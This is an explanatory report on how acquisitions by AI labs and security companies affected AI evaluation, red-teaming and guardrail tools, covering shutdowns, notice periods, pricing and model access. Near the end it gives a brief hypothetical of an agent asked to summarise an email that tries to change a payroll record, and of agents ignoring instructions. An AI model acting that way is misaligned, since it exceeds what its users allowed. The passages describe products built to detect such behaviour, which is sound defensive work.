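Keeping the code solved only part of their problem, because an SDK has to change whenever the service behind it changes. Scalar's *We wrote up the Stainless wind-down* (2026) explains that customers found it hard to replace the settings file Stainless used to decide how the SDK grouped and named its commands. The formal description of a customer's service was easier to move, because it belongs to the customer and any generator can read it. Suppose a weather company's SDK has a command called "forecasts.list", and a new generator names it "getForecasts". Every program that uses the old name will break when its developer installs the new version. Scalar sells a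 competing generator and has an interest in making the move sound manageable with the right help, but any library that other people's programs depend on has this problem.

Mendral had built an AI agent that diagnosed failures in automated software tests and repaired unreliable ones. Its two founders, Alba and Luzzardi, told customers in *The Mendral team is joining Anthropic* that the hosted product was winding down and that they would work with each customer directly. The founders expected to continue the same kind of work inside Anthropic.

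In a third example, the product closed even faster. In February 2026, Anthropic bought Vercept, a Seattle startup whose agent could operate a Mac remotely. GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit* reports that users got 30 days' notice. The headline of *Anthropic Buys and Shuts Down $50M AI Startup Vercept* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026) quotes an AI pioneer who called the deal "sad" and "disappointing".

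Anthropic closes developer tools and office agents as readily as evaluation platforms, so it probably didn't hire Humanloop's team to remove a safety tool from the market. It also closed Stainless's product, even though it bought the whole company and could have kept selling the generator.

### OpenAI's closures

OpenAI's closest parallel to the Humanloop case is Context.ai. The company sold a dashboard for judging model performance and a service that analysed transcripts to show developers how people used their applications, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI brings in Context.ai startup team*. It had raised $3.5 million. In 2025 its founders joined OpenAI to work on model evaluation, and the company wound down its products, according to McKay's *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts*.

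Neptune was a much bigger loss to outside users. Its software recorded what happened inside a model during training, so researchers could spot a failing run or compare different settings. When OpenAI agreed to buy the company in December 2025, Neptune claimed on its website to have more than 60,000 users, some of them at OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Neptune gave customers of its hosted service three months to leave and wrote guides for moving to rival products. It was still adding guides in mid-February, about two weeks before the deadline. Customers who ran Neptune on their own computers dealt separately with their account managers.

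Neptune's hosted service shut down on 6 March 2026. According to its *Service shutdown overview*, nobody can now log in, add data or recover old records. Those records may be a research group's only evidence of how it trained a model, and they are hard to recreate without paying for the training again.

OpenAI also hired the team behind Convogo, which made software for assessing business leaders. *OpenAI Acqui-hires Convogo Team, Shuts Down Leadership Software Product*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI did not buy the intellectual property and that the product closed. The data company PitchBook counted nine OpenAI acquisitions in about a year, according to Analytics Insight, which reports that OpenAI mostly absorbed the teams and shut down the original products.

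| Startup | What it sold | Lab | What the lab took | What happened to the hosted or paid product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context.ai | Model evaluation | OpenAI | Founders | Wound down |
| Humanloop | Model evaluation | Anthropic | Team | Closed after 53 days' notice |
| Neptune | Training records | OpenAI | Company | Closed after about three months' notice |
| Convogo | Leadership assessment | OpenAI | Team | Closed |
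| Vercept | Computer-use agent | Anthropic | Company | Closing announced with about 30 days' notice |
| Stainless | SDK generator | Anthropic | Company | Closed to new customers at once, then wound down |
| Mendral | Agent for fixing software tests | Anthropic | Team | Wound down |
| Opaque | Confidential computing | Anthropic | Team and technology, form disputed | Reported to be ending |

Lemley and McCreary warned that many technologies disappear within a few years of a sale. The products in this table with known dates disappeared within a few months.

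### Products that stayed open

The clearest exception is Promptfoo, which OpenAI bought and kept running. Statsig, whose software lets companies test changes to their apps, is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* announced that the startup's founder would lead product engineering for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI clearly wanted him for its own products, but a service can continue after its founder leaves.

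Ona, which runs coding agents in the cloud, kept operating while its sale was pending, but with fewer models. It expected to lose access to Anthropic's models before the deal closed, so it stopped supplying them in its cloud service and moved customers' automated jobs to the closest OpenAI equivalent. Business customers with their own Anthropic accounts could keep using them for the time being, though Ona advised them to switch too. Customers who had chosen Ona to use Anthropic's models lost much of the benefit.

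The difference may depend on what the lab wants the tool for. OpenAI already used Neptune, and Anthropic already used Stainless and reportedly Opaque. In those deals the lab took over one of its own suppliers and could keep benefiting from the staff's work without serving anyone else. OpenAI wanted Promptfoo's features for a platform it sells to businesses, so it had a reason to keep outside users. Nobody has tested this explanation on a larger set of deals, and it doesn't cover Humanloop, which has not been reported to have supplied Anthropic.

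### The labs' case for closing the product

The labs argue that the teams they hire can do more good inside the lab. Brad Abrams, who leads product work on Anthropic's API, said the Humanloop team's experience in tooling and evaluation would be "invaluable" for the company's work on safety and on useful AI systems, according to a Sifted report that BeBeez republished. Anthropic said Vercept's expertise bore directly on some of Anthropic's hardest problems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to expand the capabilities of AI computer use*. Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform engineering, expected the Stainless team to improve Claude's ability to connect to data and tools, according to the company.

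OpenAI's argument for buying Neptune is the most specific. In a statement that Neptune published, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to "integrate their tools deep into our training stack" to give researchers a better view of how models learn. A tool that reveals a fault while a lab is training a model can help every later user of that model, whereas at a startup it helps only the startup's customers. If Humanloop's former staff improve how Anthropic tests Claude, they may also help far more people than Humanloop served.

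This argument is plausible, but outsiders have little means of checking it. The same skills can make a model safer or more capable, and Abrams mentioned both aims in one sentence. A lab's internal tests also can't replace what the customers lost. Testing inside Anthropic doesn't show a company how its support chatbot behaves with the company's own instructions and documents, or whether a competing lab's model would do better, which the company often needs to know too.

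The other defence is that a small startup might have failed anyway. This is quite believable for Humanloop, which had raised less than $8 million in five years and worked in a crowded market. Four competitors approached its customers in a single forum thread, and Humanloop wrote in its migration guide that there were now "many great tools" for the job. The crowding also limited the harm, because customers could switch to another tool.

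A sale to a company that isn't a lab would not necessarily have saved Humanloop's product. Helicone sold similar prompt management and monitoring tools, and it went into maintenance mode after Mintlify, a documentation company, bought it, according to Langfuse, a competitor. Maintenance mode usually means the service keeps running but gets no significant new features, which is still better for customers than deletion.

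The defence is much weaker for the larger companies. Investors had valued Opaque at about $300 million eight months before its team left, Stainless reportedly attracted an offer of similar size, and Neptune had tens of thousands of users. A high valuation does not guarantee survival, and none of these companies has published accounts showing how long its money would have lasted. But Fiddler, which sold evaluation software as Humanloop did, stayed independent until November 2026, when it agreed to be bought by a security vendor for roughly $400 million.

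## What happens when a lab buys a testing tool and keeps it running?

Promptfoo's users lost little in the first eight months after OpenAI agreed to buy it. In November 2026 the basic program was still free under the same licence and still tested models from OpenAI's competitors, and the paid versions were still available. But a tool owned by one lab also depends on other labs, which can stop supplying their models to a competitor's product. Ona, the coding-agent company, had this problem before OpenAI had finished buying it.

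### How Promptfoo works

A Promptfoo user writes a file that lists prompts, models and test cases. In an example from Cankurt's *Promptfoo*, the file has two prompts, one asking for a helpful answer and the other for an expert's answer, each with a blank for the question. The file names an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, and the test cases supply two questions, one about the capital of France and one about quantum computing. Promptfoo puts each question into each prompt and sends the four resulting prompts to both models, so the user gets eight answers to compare.

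Each test case also has a rule for grading the answer, which Promptfoo calls an assertion. An answer about France passes if it contains the word "Paris". Checking for one word wouldn't show whether an explanation of quantum computing is good, so a second language model judges whether a non-technical person could understand it. Other assertions check for exact wording, a required data format, or closeness in meaning to a reference answer. Unlike a rule that looks for "Paris", a model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, and it could also favour its own maker's models.

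Promptfoo shows each model's results side by side, including its response time and the share of tests it passed. A developer who wants to switch to a cheaper model can add it to the file, run the tests again and see what gets worse.

The program runs on the user's computer. To use an outside model, the user supplies an API key, a secret code that the model's maker uses to identify which account to charge. The prompts then go to that maker, as Cankurt points out, although Promptfoo advertises that prompts "never leave your machine".

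Red teaming is less self-contained. Some attack plugins need a language model to invent attacks and grade the replies, and Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* gives this as the reason for a monthly limit on free use. This suggests that the company pays for that model. If so, some free red teaming depends on a hosted service that OpenAI now controls, even though the program itself is on the user's computer.

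### What was free and what was paid

The free version includes every evaluation feature, every supported model provider, and up to 10,000 probes a month. A probe is one request to the application being tested. A scan that tried 20 single-message attacks for each of 50 weaknesses would use 1,000 probes, so a small team could run ten of these scans a month without paying. Attacks that take several messages use more probes.

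The paid Enterprise version adds features for large organisations, including shared dashboards, continuous monitoring, control over what each employee can see, and guaranteed support. Promptfoo can host it, or the customer can buy an On-Premise version and run it on its own infrastructure. Promptfoo negotiates the price with each customer. Even the free version supports all the providers, so nobody has to pay extra to test a competitor's model.

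### What OpenAI agreed to buy

OpenAI announced its acquisition of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026. Promptfoo's earlier valuation is uncertain. SecurityWeek reported $86 million and CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* reported about $119 million, though both cited PitchBook.

Promptfoo had 23 employees. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo claimed that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 used it each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gave lower figures, possibly from an earlier date, of 125,000 developers and some 30 Fortune 500 companies. Even 125,000 is about twice as many users as Neptune claimed before OpenAI shut it down, so a large following alone probably doesn't explain why OpenAI kept Promptfoo running.

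A better explanation is Promptfoo's place in OpenAI's plans for Frontier, its agent platform. OpenAI (2026) planned to make automated attacks a standard part of the platform, to find weaknesses such as data leaks, misuse of tools and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). Businesses that already test with Promptfoo are likely customers for Frontier. But work on Frontier also competes with the existing tool for the staff's time. D'Angelo, one of Promptfoo's two founders, wrote on LinkedIn that the team would be building inside Frontier once the deal closed, according to CRN.

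The sale was still subject to closing conditions when it was announced, but it appears to have closed within a week. Promptfoo added an update to its project page, dated 16 March 2026, that reads "Promptfoo has joined OpenAI", and the page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

### The promises and the record

The founders and OpenAI made several commitments when they announced the sale.

| Promise | Who made it | Record by November 2026 |
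|---|---|---|
| Keep the program open source | Founders and OpenAI | Kept |
| Support models from many makers | Founders | Kept |
| Keep serving existing customers | Founders and OpenAI | Paid plans still on offer, quality of support unknown |
| Build the technology into Frontier | OpenAI | Unconfirmed |

None of these promises came with an end date. The promise to support many makers' models is also weaker than it looks, because the founders made it and they now work for OpenAI. In its own announcement, OpenAI committed to continue building the open-source project but did not mention competitors' models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also pledged on X to keep the current licence and support existing customers.

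**Licence and releases.** Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* checked the project's GitHub repository on 9 November. The licence was still MIT, the latest release was from 25 October, and someone had changed the code on the day of the check. Nearly 27,000 people had starred the project, which is a rough measure of popularity. Nvidia's garak, the next most popular of the ten open-source tools compared, had about 10,000 stars.

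Work on the tool continued beyond the first few weeks after the sale. A public copy from August 2026 contains 8,699 recorded changes, 512 more than an earlier snapshot also taken after the sale. This count doesn't separate major new features from typo fixes, but it does rule out the possibility that the tool was only being maintained.

**Outside contributors.** By Cankurt's count, 394 people had contributed code by early November. Most must be outsiders, because the company had only 23 employees. But the figure covers the project's whole history, so it doesn't show whether outsiders kept contributing after the sale. Promptfoo still invites outside contributions. GitHub also lists 2,663 forks, but a fork on GitHub is any copy a user makes, even to try out a small change, so the number doesn't show how many groups would be ready to take over if OpenAI lost interest.

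**Supported models.** Releases since the sale have added OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a newer version of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and more features for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several makers. Sacra lists Google and the French lab Mistral among the other providers. Promptfoo therefore passes the simplest test of model neutrality, but a list of supported models can't show whether it treats them equally when it attacks and grades them.

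Promptfoo's price page still listed the paid Enterprise and On-Premise versions after the sale, with a button for booking a demo. That is much better than what Humanloop's customers got. But the page doesn't show how quickly staff answer customers, whether OpenAI has renewed old contracts on the same terms, or how many new customers have signed up.

Cankurt still called the project's future unclear in November. That forecast is fair, since OpenAI could change course at any time, but it leaves out the founders' stated plans and the months of steady releases.

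### OpenAI's own red-teaming service

OpenAI now offers a managed red-teaming service under its own name. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes it as an option for enterprise customers who need more coordination, review and reporting than a program on one developer's computer can provide. The same page recommends Promptfoo to anyone who wants an open-source tool.

This service overlaps with Promptfoo Enterprise, which also adds reports and teamwork features to the free program. OpenAI doesn't explain in its description of the service how the two are related. The service might use Promptfoo's technology, and it might eventually replace the Enterprise version. In that case, large customers would buy it as part of OpenAI's wider platform instead of buying Promptfoo as a standalone product. OpenAI doesn't mention Frontier in the description either, so the service's existence doesn't confirm that the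 planned integration has happened.

Customers of the managed service may submit only code and other assets that they own or have permission to test. They also need OpenAI's written consent before using the service to look for weaknesses in anyone else's code, including open-source code. These rules are a sensible precaution against helping attackers, but they also restrict outside researchers who want to examine someone else's published software. The MIT licence for the free program, Promptfoo, has no such condition, although researchers must still obey the law and the terms of any model they test.

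### OpenAI closed its own tool and recommended Promptfoo

After buying Promptfoo, OpenAI closed one of its own products, whereas in most of the earlier cases the lab closed the startup's product. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down Evals, its hosted service for scoring model outputs, and recommended that users move to Promptfoo. Evals would become read-only on 31 October and shut down on 30 November. Its users had 180 days to leave, compared with 53 for Humanloop's customers.

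OpenAI now sends its own customers to Promptfoo, which is stronger evidence of its intentions than anything it promised in March. If it neglected the tool, those customers would be among the first to suffer. OpenAI could still change its mind, but it would have more to lose than before.

Moving from Evals to Promptfoo has drawbacks for users, though. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains that Evals could also test models from Google and Anthropic, without the user needing an account with either company. OpenAI covered the cost up to a monthly limit of $5 to $200, depending on how much the customer used its platform. On Promptfoo, users normally bring their own API keys and pay each company themselves. They also work with a text file and typed commands instead of a dashboard. Programmers may prefer this because they can keep the tests next to their code, but it is harder for colleagues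 who don't program.

Moving the tests took work as well. In *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum, a user called cboisen reported that the migration guide described a button for exporting a test as a ready-made Promptfoo file, but that the button was missing. The only export available was a file of past results, which, another participant explained, lacks the prompts, models and grading rules needed to run the test again. According to the current guide, users should rebuild each test by hand, and scores based on similarity in meaning may differ in the new system. A team that sees a sudden change in such a score after the move therefore can't assume that its application got worse.

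### How a competing lab can end neutrality from outside

Promptfoo could lose access to a competitor's models even if OpenAI keeps every promise about the tool. A testing tool is useful only for models it can reach, and each lab decides who may use its API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model.

How easily a lab can cut off a tool depends on who holds the account. If the tool's vendor buys access to the model and resells it, the lab can cut off every customer at once by cancelling one contract. If customers use their own API keys, the lab has a separate agreement with each of them. IDC (2026), a market research firm, notes that individual keys make it easier for a lab to see who uses its models and to enforce its terms.

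Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy the company for $3 billion. Windsurf objected that it had always been willing to pay for access. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* suggests that Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of a future OpenAI product, and perhaps also to keep Claude's outputs from a competitor. Those outputs are valuable because a lab can use them to train its own models.

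OpenAI has since done much the same to Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought it. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes models that compete with OpenAI's. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). It also withheld its newer models from Cursor during the notice period. OpenAI's contract let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed hands. Change-of-control clauses can therefore protect suppliers as well as customers when the other party is sold.

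OpenAI said it acted because it didn't trust Elon Musk's companies to follow its terms. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. IDC says the decision helps Codex too, OpenAI's own coding agent, which competes with Cursor. Both motives may be real, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed, but either way customers can no longer use the model in the tool.

### Ona lost a supplier before it changed owners

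Ona is the new name of Gitpod GmbH, a German company, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Run Codex Coding Agents for Hours* (2026). It gives coding agents a secure cloud workspace where they can keep working for hours after a developer closes the laptop. Customers can keep that workspace inside their own cloud accounts and control what the agents can access. Landgraf wrote in *Ona is joining OpenAI* that the customers included a large European drug company and the oldest bank in the United States.

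OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would buy Ona and add its technology to Codex. The deal needed regulatory approval, and OpenAI said the two companies would remain separate until then. It closed on 10 August, 60 days after the announcement.

According to Ona, Anthropic said it intended to end the company's access to Claude "sometime this week" and linked the decision to Ona's planned sale to OpenAI. Ona switched to OpenAI's models immediately, so customers without their own Anthropic accounts were using them while Ona was still independent.

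Enterprise customers with their own Anthropic keys kept access to Claude because Anthropic had not asked Ona to block them, though Ona was "not confident" that this would last. Ona advised them to switch to Codex. That may have been prudent, but Ona was about to join the team that makes Codex, so it had its own reason to recommend it. Ona also said that its commitment to choice would not change, and customers could still run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an Ona workspace.

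The notice gives only Ona's side, and it is unclear whether Anthropic later blocked customers' own keys. But what happened shows why it is risky to rely on promises made at a sale. Ona wanted to keep offering a choice of models, but it had to withdraw Claude from its cloud service even before OpenAI owned the company, because a third company controlled the supply.

### Why Promptfoo is less exposed than Ona

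Promptfoo's free program works more like the part of Ona's service that survived. A bank that uses it to test Claude has its own agreement with Anthropic, pays Anthropic directly, and sends the tests from its own computers, so Anthropic has no Promptfoo account to cancel. To stop the tests, Anthropic would have to detect and block Promptfoo's traffic or forbid its customers from using the tool. Either would annoy businesses that are deciding whether Claude is good enough to buy.

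Anthropic also has less reason to object to a testing tool than to a rival coding product. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude, accusing the company of breaking commercial terms that forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude*. But The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A business that runs Promptfoo to choose between two models is doing something very close to benchmarking.

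This makes a cut-off less likely but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic didn't say whether OpenAI itself would qualify for the exception, which could matter for Promptfoo's upkeep. When Anthropic changes how its API works, someone has to update Promptfoo and check the result against a live Claude model. If OpenAI's staff couldn't get access, outside contributors with their own Anthropic accounts could do this, since the code is open. There is no sign of trouble so far, and Promptfoo has added support for new Claude models since the sale.

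Anthropic could object to Promptfoo's hosted service even if it had no complaint about tests on customers' own machines. When Promptfoo runs the Enterprise version for a customer, Claude's answers may pass through computers that OpenAI controls. IDC identified a similar risk in the Cursor case, where a company with a competing model could collect another lab's outputs in large, well-organised quantities. A business that depends on testing Claude can reduce this risk by choosing the free program or the On-Premise version, and by keeping its API keys in its own name.

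## What happens to a paid product when a cybersecurity company buys it?

The product usually stays on sale as part of the buyer's security platform, under a new name. Cisco built Robust Intelligence's technology into AI Defense, Palo Alto Networks put Protect AI's into Prisma AIRS, and Check Point put Lakera's into its AI Defense Plane. Customers can still get some version of each, which is better than what Humanloop's customers got. Whether customers can buy one tool without the rest of the platform depends on the vendor and sometimes on the tool.

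| | Robust Intelligence | Protect AI | Lakera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Cisco | Palo Alto Networks | Check Point |
| Sale announced | Aug 2024 | 28 Apr 2025 | 16 Sept 2025 |
| Sale closed | Oct 2024 | 22 July 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| New platform | AI Defense | Prisma AIRS | AI Defense Plane |
| Parts on sale separately | Testing and guardrail, but not file scanning | Unclear | Guardrail and red teaming |

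### New names

Palo Alto Networks had already named Prisma AIRS when it agreed to buy Protect AI, but it kept using the Protect AI brand for at least a few weeks after the deal closed. In August 2025, it advertised separate booths for the two companies at a security conference.

Lakera's products have changed names more than once. Before the sale, Lakera sold a guardrail called Lakera Guard and a red-teaming tool called Lakera Red, SecurityWeek reported. Check Point's purchase of Lakera closed on 22 October 2025, according to *A complete guide to Lakera pricing in 2026* (Putri, 2026). On 23 March 2026, Check Point launched the AI Defense Plane, with modules called AI Application & Agent Security and AI Red Teaming (KBI.Media, *Check Point Launches AI Defense Plane to Secure the Agentic Enterprise*, 2026). By June, it was calling its message checks "AI Guardrails" and using "AI Agent Security"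 for a wider product that also finds a company's agents and rates their risks.

Check Point has even put the new names into its old announcement. SalesTechStar's *Check Point Acquires Lakera to Deliver End-to-End AI Security for Enterprises* reproduces the September 2025 text, which gives Lakera Red and Lakera Guard as the startup's main products. The version now on Check Point's website calls them Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security (Check Point, 2025). Lakera sold nothing under those names at the time, so the page misleads anyone who uses it to find out what the startup sold. This was probably a bulk edit, because the page now also contains odd phrases such as "Check Point to secure the cloud", where another product name seems to have dropped out.

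A vendor can rename a product without publishing an end-of-sale notice by letting the old subscription run out and offering the new product at renewal. Cisco doesn't appear to have published a notice for Robust Intelligence's original software. Lakera's documentation was still online at its old web address in November 2026, under Check Point's *Assess, monitor, protect and control your AI agents*. Customers keep their service, but they may never get a clear date for when the old terms end.

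### Cisco sells Robust Intelligence's tools in packages

Robust Intelligence made automated tests for AI models and a guardrail it called an AI Firewall. SecurityWeek reported that Cisco was already an investor when it agreed to buy the startup. Cisco now describes the startup's work as "foundational" to its AI Defense product, and NAND Research, an analyst firm, traces the AI Defense guardrail to the startup's firewall.

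Cisco (2026) lists three packages in its data sheet from May 2026:

| Package | Tests | Guardrail | Scanning of model files and agent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation Essentials | Yes | No | No |
| Runtime Essentials | No | Yes | No |
| Advantage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company can still buy the tests or the guardrail alone, but to get the scanner it has to buy all three tools. Customers manage every package in Security Cloud Control, Cisco's console for its security products, according to Cisco's *Administration Licenses* (2025).

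Under the contract terms in Cisco's *Offer Description AI Defense* (2025), the price depends on the number of AI applications the customer protects. Cisco assumes that each application will send the guardrail up to 10 million queries a year, or about 27,000 a day, and asks customers who keep going well over that to negotiate. Customers can move to a larger package during the subscription but not to a smaller one.

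Some of the terms connect AI Defense to other Cisco products. Customers who buy Advantage or Runtime Essentials can also use Multicloud Defense, a separate Cisco product for protecting cloud networks, with an allowance of 3,504 "gateway hours" per application per year. If a gateway hour means one gateway running for one hour, that is enough to run one gateway for 40% of the year. A customer with one application who ran a gateway all year would exceed the allowance, and Cisco could require that customer to buy more. AI Access, the part of AI Defense that governs employees' use of outside AI tools, works only with a particular package of Cisco Secure Access, another separate product.

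Cisco also forbids customers to publish performance results for AI Defense, including comparisons with competing products, without its written consent. This makes it hard for prospective customers to learn from others whether the guardrail got better or worse after the sale. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software, lists the product as *Cisco AI Defense powered by Security Cloud Control*, with no customer reviews and a price available only on request.

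Robust Intelligence's chief executive, Yaron Singer, welcomed the sale and said in Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* that he expected his company's platform to play an "integral role" in Cisco's security products. Cisco also credits the startup as the core of Foundation AI, its AI security research group. This suggests that at least some of the startup's researchers stayed after the sale, but Cisco doesn't name them or say how long they stayed.

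### Check Point publishes prices for Lakera's tools

Lakera's products are easier to follow, because Check Point gives yearly prices in AWS Marketplace's *Check Point AI Defense Plane*.

| Product | Price per year | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, 10 million requests | $74,000 | 0.74 cents per request |
| Red teaming, 1,000 scans | $52,000 | $52 per scan |
| Controls on employees' AI use | $100 per user, or $44 for the browser-only version | – |

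Check Point lists a separate price for each product and also offers private quotes. The separate prices suggest that a customer can buy the guardrail without the red-teaming tool or a Check Point firewall. According to Putri, Lakera priced its enterprise plan individually, so there is no earlier public price for comparison. The store's rating of 4.5 out of 5 comes from 229 reviews on another website, and the ones shown are about Check Point SASE, a network-access product, so the rating doesn't help a buyer judge Lakera's tools.

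Lakera's red-teaming tool took longer to return to general sale than the guardrail. At the March 2026 launch, Check Point offered agent security immediately but put red teaming in "limited release". A customer who wanted to buy the tool that spring might have had to wait, though the limit may have applied only to a new version. The tool has since appeared in Amazon's store at a public price.

Check Point has kept developing the guardrail. Its *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) announced a detector for actions that don't match what the user asked for. If a user asks an agent to summarise an email and the agent tries to change a payroll record, the detector should flag the attempt. Customers can also list which tools an agent may use. Their applications still send messages for checking through the Guard API, so customers probably didn't have to rewrite their software when the product changed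 names.

Better advertised numbers don't prove that the guardrail improved. Before the sale, Lakera claimed to detect more than 98% of attacks. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Data Sheet*, issued in 2026 under Check Point's copyright, claims 99.8% "detection accuracy", which may be a different measure. Accuracy usually counts every correct decision, including letting harmless messages through. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 messages are attacks, and a guardrail catches eight of them and flags no harmless messages. It has made 998 correct decisions, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but it has caught only 80% of the attacks. Customers should ask how many attacks the tool misses and test it on their own traffic.

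David Haber, Lakera's co-founder and chief executive, stayed after the sale and was Check Point's vice president for AI security when the AI Defense Plane launched, five months after the deal closed. He is the only Lakera founder quoted in CIO&Leader's *Check Point Launches AI Defense Plane to Secure the Agentic Enterprise*, which doesn't show whether the other two founders or the research team were still there.

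Check Point also promised to make Lakera's Zurich headquarters the foundation of its global centre for AI security. The March 2026 announcement credits technology from Lakera and Cyata, another startup Check Point bought, but doesn't mention Zurich or the centre. This is weak evidence either way, since a product launch announcement is unlikely to discuss office locations. Whether Check Point still hires AI security researchers in Zurich would be a better test.

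### Protect AI became part of Prisma AIRS

Protect AI's technology contributed to Prisma AIRS, a Palo Alto Networks product that scans models, attacks them to find weaknesses and protects them while they run. Palo Alto Networks expected all of the startup's founders and employees to join. Ian Swanson, Protect AI's co-founder and chief executive, became vice president of product for Prisma AIRS, which should have given him more influence over the product's future than a general advisory job would have.

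Palo Alto Networks didn't say in either announcement what would happen to existing Protect AI contracts, or whether customers could still buy the file scanner without the rest of Prisma AIRS, but emphasised the single platform. Leidos, a government contractor that was an early Protect AI user and a partner of both companies, praised the chance to "rely on a single vendor" for testing, scanning and protection. That is good evidence that some large customers wanted the combination, though a partner quoted in a press release was unlikely to object.

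A vendor can sell the same tool on its own and as part of a platform, so putting the technology into Prisma AIRS doesn't prove that the old product ended. A customer who depends on the scanner should ask whether Palo Alto Networks will renew it as a separate product, and get the answer written into the contract.

### How a tool becomes a feature

Bundling means selling several products together. After a purchase, a vendor can bundle a startup's tool in several ways, some of which leave the customer more choice than others:

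- **A shared contract.** The customer can still choose individual tools, but buys them all under one agreement.
- **A package.** The vendor includes the tool in a larger set, as Cisco does with its scanner in Advantage.
- **A required product.** The tool works only if the customer also has another product from the same vendor, as with Cisco's AI Access.

CrowdStrike's version of the shared contract is called Falcon Flex. Customers commit to spending a certain amount and can then add products from CrowdStrike's Falcon platform. They can easily try a new AI security tool because the legal and purchasing work is already done. A rival startup has to persuade these customers to approve a new supplier and find a new budget, even if its tool is better.

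Building a guardrail into a platform also has a technical advantage, because the guardrail can then cover more applications without changes to their code. A guardrail has to receive each message before it can block anything. If it is a separate service, a developer normally adds a step to the application that sends each message to the guardrail and waits for the result. A security team that wants to protect 50 applications must persuade the developers of all 50 to do this, and it may not know about some of the applications. A vendor that already runs equipment the traffic passes through can apply the guardrail there. Cisco's data sheet describes this kind of enforcement in the network, together with tools that search a company's cloud accounts for AI models and agents.

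This convenience makes the guardrail harder to replace. A company that added a separate guardrail to its code can switch by pointing the application at a different service and adapting the message format. If the guardrail runs inside the company's network equipment, the company may first have to find another way to see the traffic. It may decide that keeping a weaker guardrail is cheaper than changing its network.

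A platform can also combine tools that each do only part of a job. A monitor may detect that an agent is ignoring its instructions but be unable to stop it. CrowdStrike, which has software on its customers' computers, plans to sell Fiddler's monitoring alongside its own control for shutting down agents. If the two work together as planned, a customer could detect and stop a misbehaving agent with one vendor's products.

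### Who gains and who loses

Large companies that already use the buyer's products probably gain the most. They get a new tool from a supplier they have already approved, and their security staff can manage it in a console they know. Managed service providers, which run security for other companies, benefit similarly. One argument for Check Point's purchase of Lakera, quoted by ChannelE2E, was that these providers could offer AI protection through the Check Point portal they already used. Many of their clients are too small to buy and run a specialised guardrail themselves, so bundling may give them protection they would not have bought separately.

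Smaller companies that buy for themselves have more to lose. Lakera's free plan allowed 10,000 requests a month in September 2026, by Putri's account, or 120,000 a year. The smallest quantity of guardrail requests in Check Point's price list is 10 million. A company that needs 1 million requests a year would far exceed the free plan but use only a tenth of that quantity, so at the list price it would effectively pay 7.4 cents per request instead of 0.74 cents. It could ask for a private quote, but Putri complains that this can add weeks or months to a purchase. Her article appears on the website of a company that sells customer-support software at fixed prices, and it recommends that software as an alternative.

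The pricing unit also affects who pays more. Suppose one company has a single chatbot that handles 10 million messages a year, and another has 20 internal assistants that handle half a million each. If each message counts as one request, both would pay $74,000 for 10 million requests under Check Point's listed terms. Under Cisco's terms, the first company would pay for one application and the second for 20. Cisco's prices are private, so this doesn't show which vendor is cheaper for either company. But a startup's customer could face a very different bill after a sale if the new owner charges by a different unit, even if the tool stays the same.

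The position is most awkward for customers who use a competing security platform. A bank with Palo Alto Networks firewalls can still buy Cisco's guardrail, but it benefits less from the connections to Cisco's network products and has to manage a second console. If Cisco required its own equipment for every feature, the bank would have to give up the tool or change platforms. Cisco requires it only for AI Access. According to its data sheet, the other features are available in several forms, including one that keeps sensitive traffic inside the customer's own cloud account or data centre.

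### CalypsoAI, Prompt Security and Pangea

The buyers of these three startups also wanted to extend platforms they already sold. These deals support the pattern only weakly, because a buyer's motive doesn't show whether customers can still buy the original tool on its own.

### Fiddler and Dreadnode have new homes before they have new owners

CrowdStrike announced on 2 November 2026 that it had agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) reports that Fiddler will become Falcon Observe. CrowdStrike expects to complete both purchases and make both products generally available in the quarter ending in January 2027.

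Fiddler's software records what agents do, so a company can trace the steps behind a decision or notice when an agent's behaviour changes. It works with several common tools for building agents, including ones from Amazon and Google. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attack methods against a model or agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. These descriptions don't specify how CrowdStrike will sell the products. "Generally available" normally means that any customer can buy a product, but customers may still need a subscription to the wider Falcon platform.

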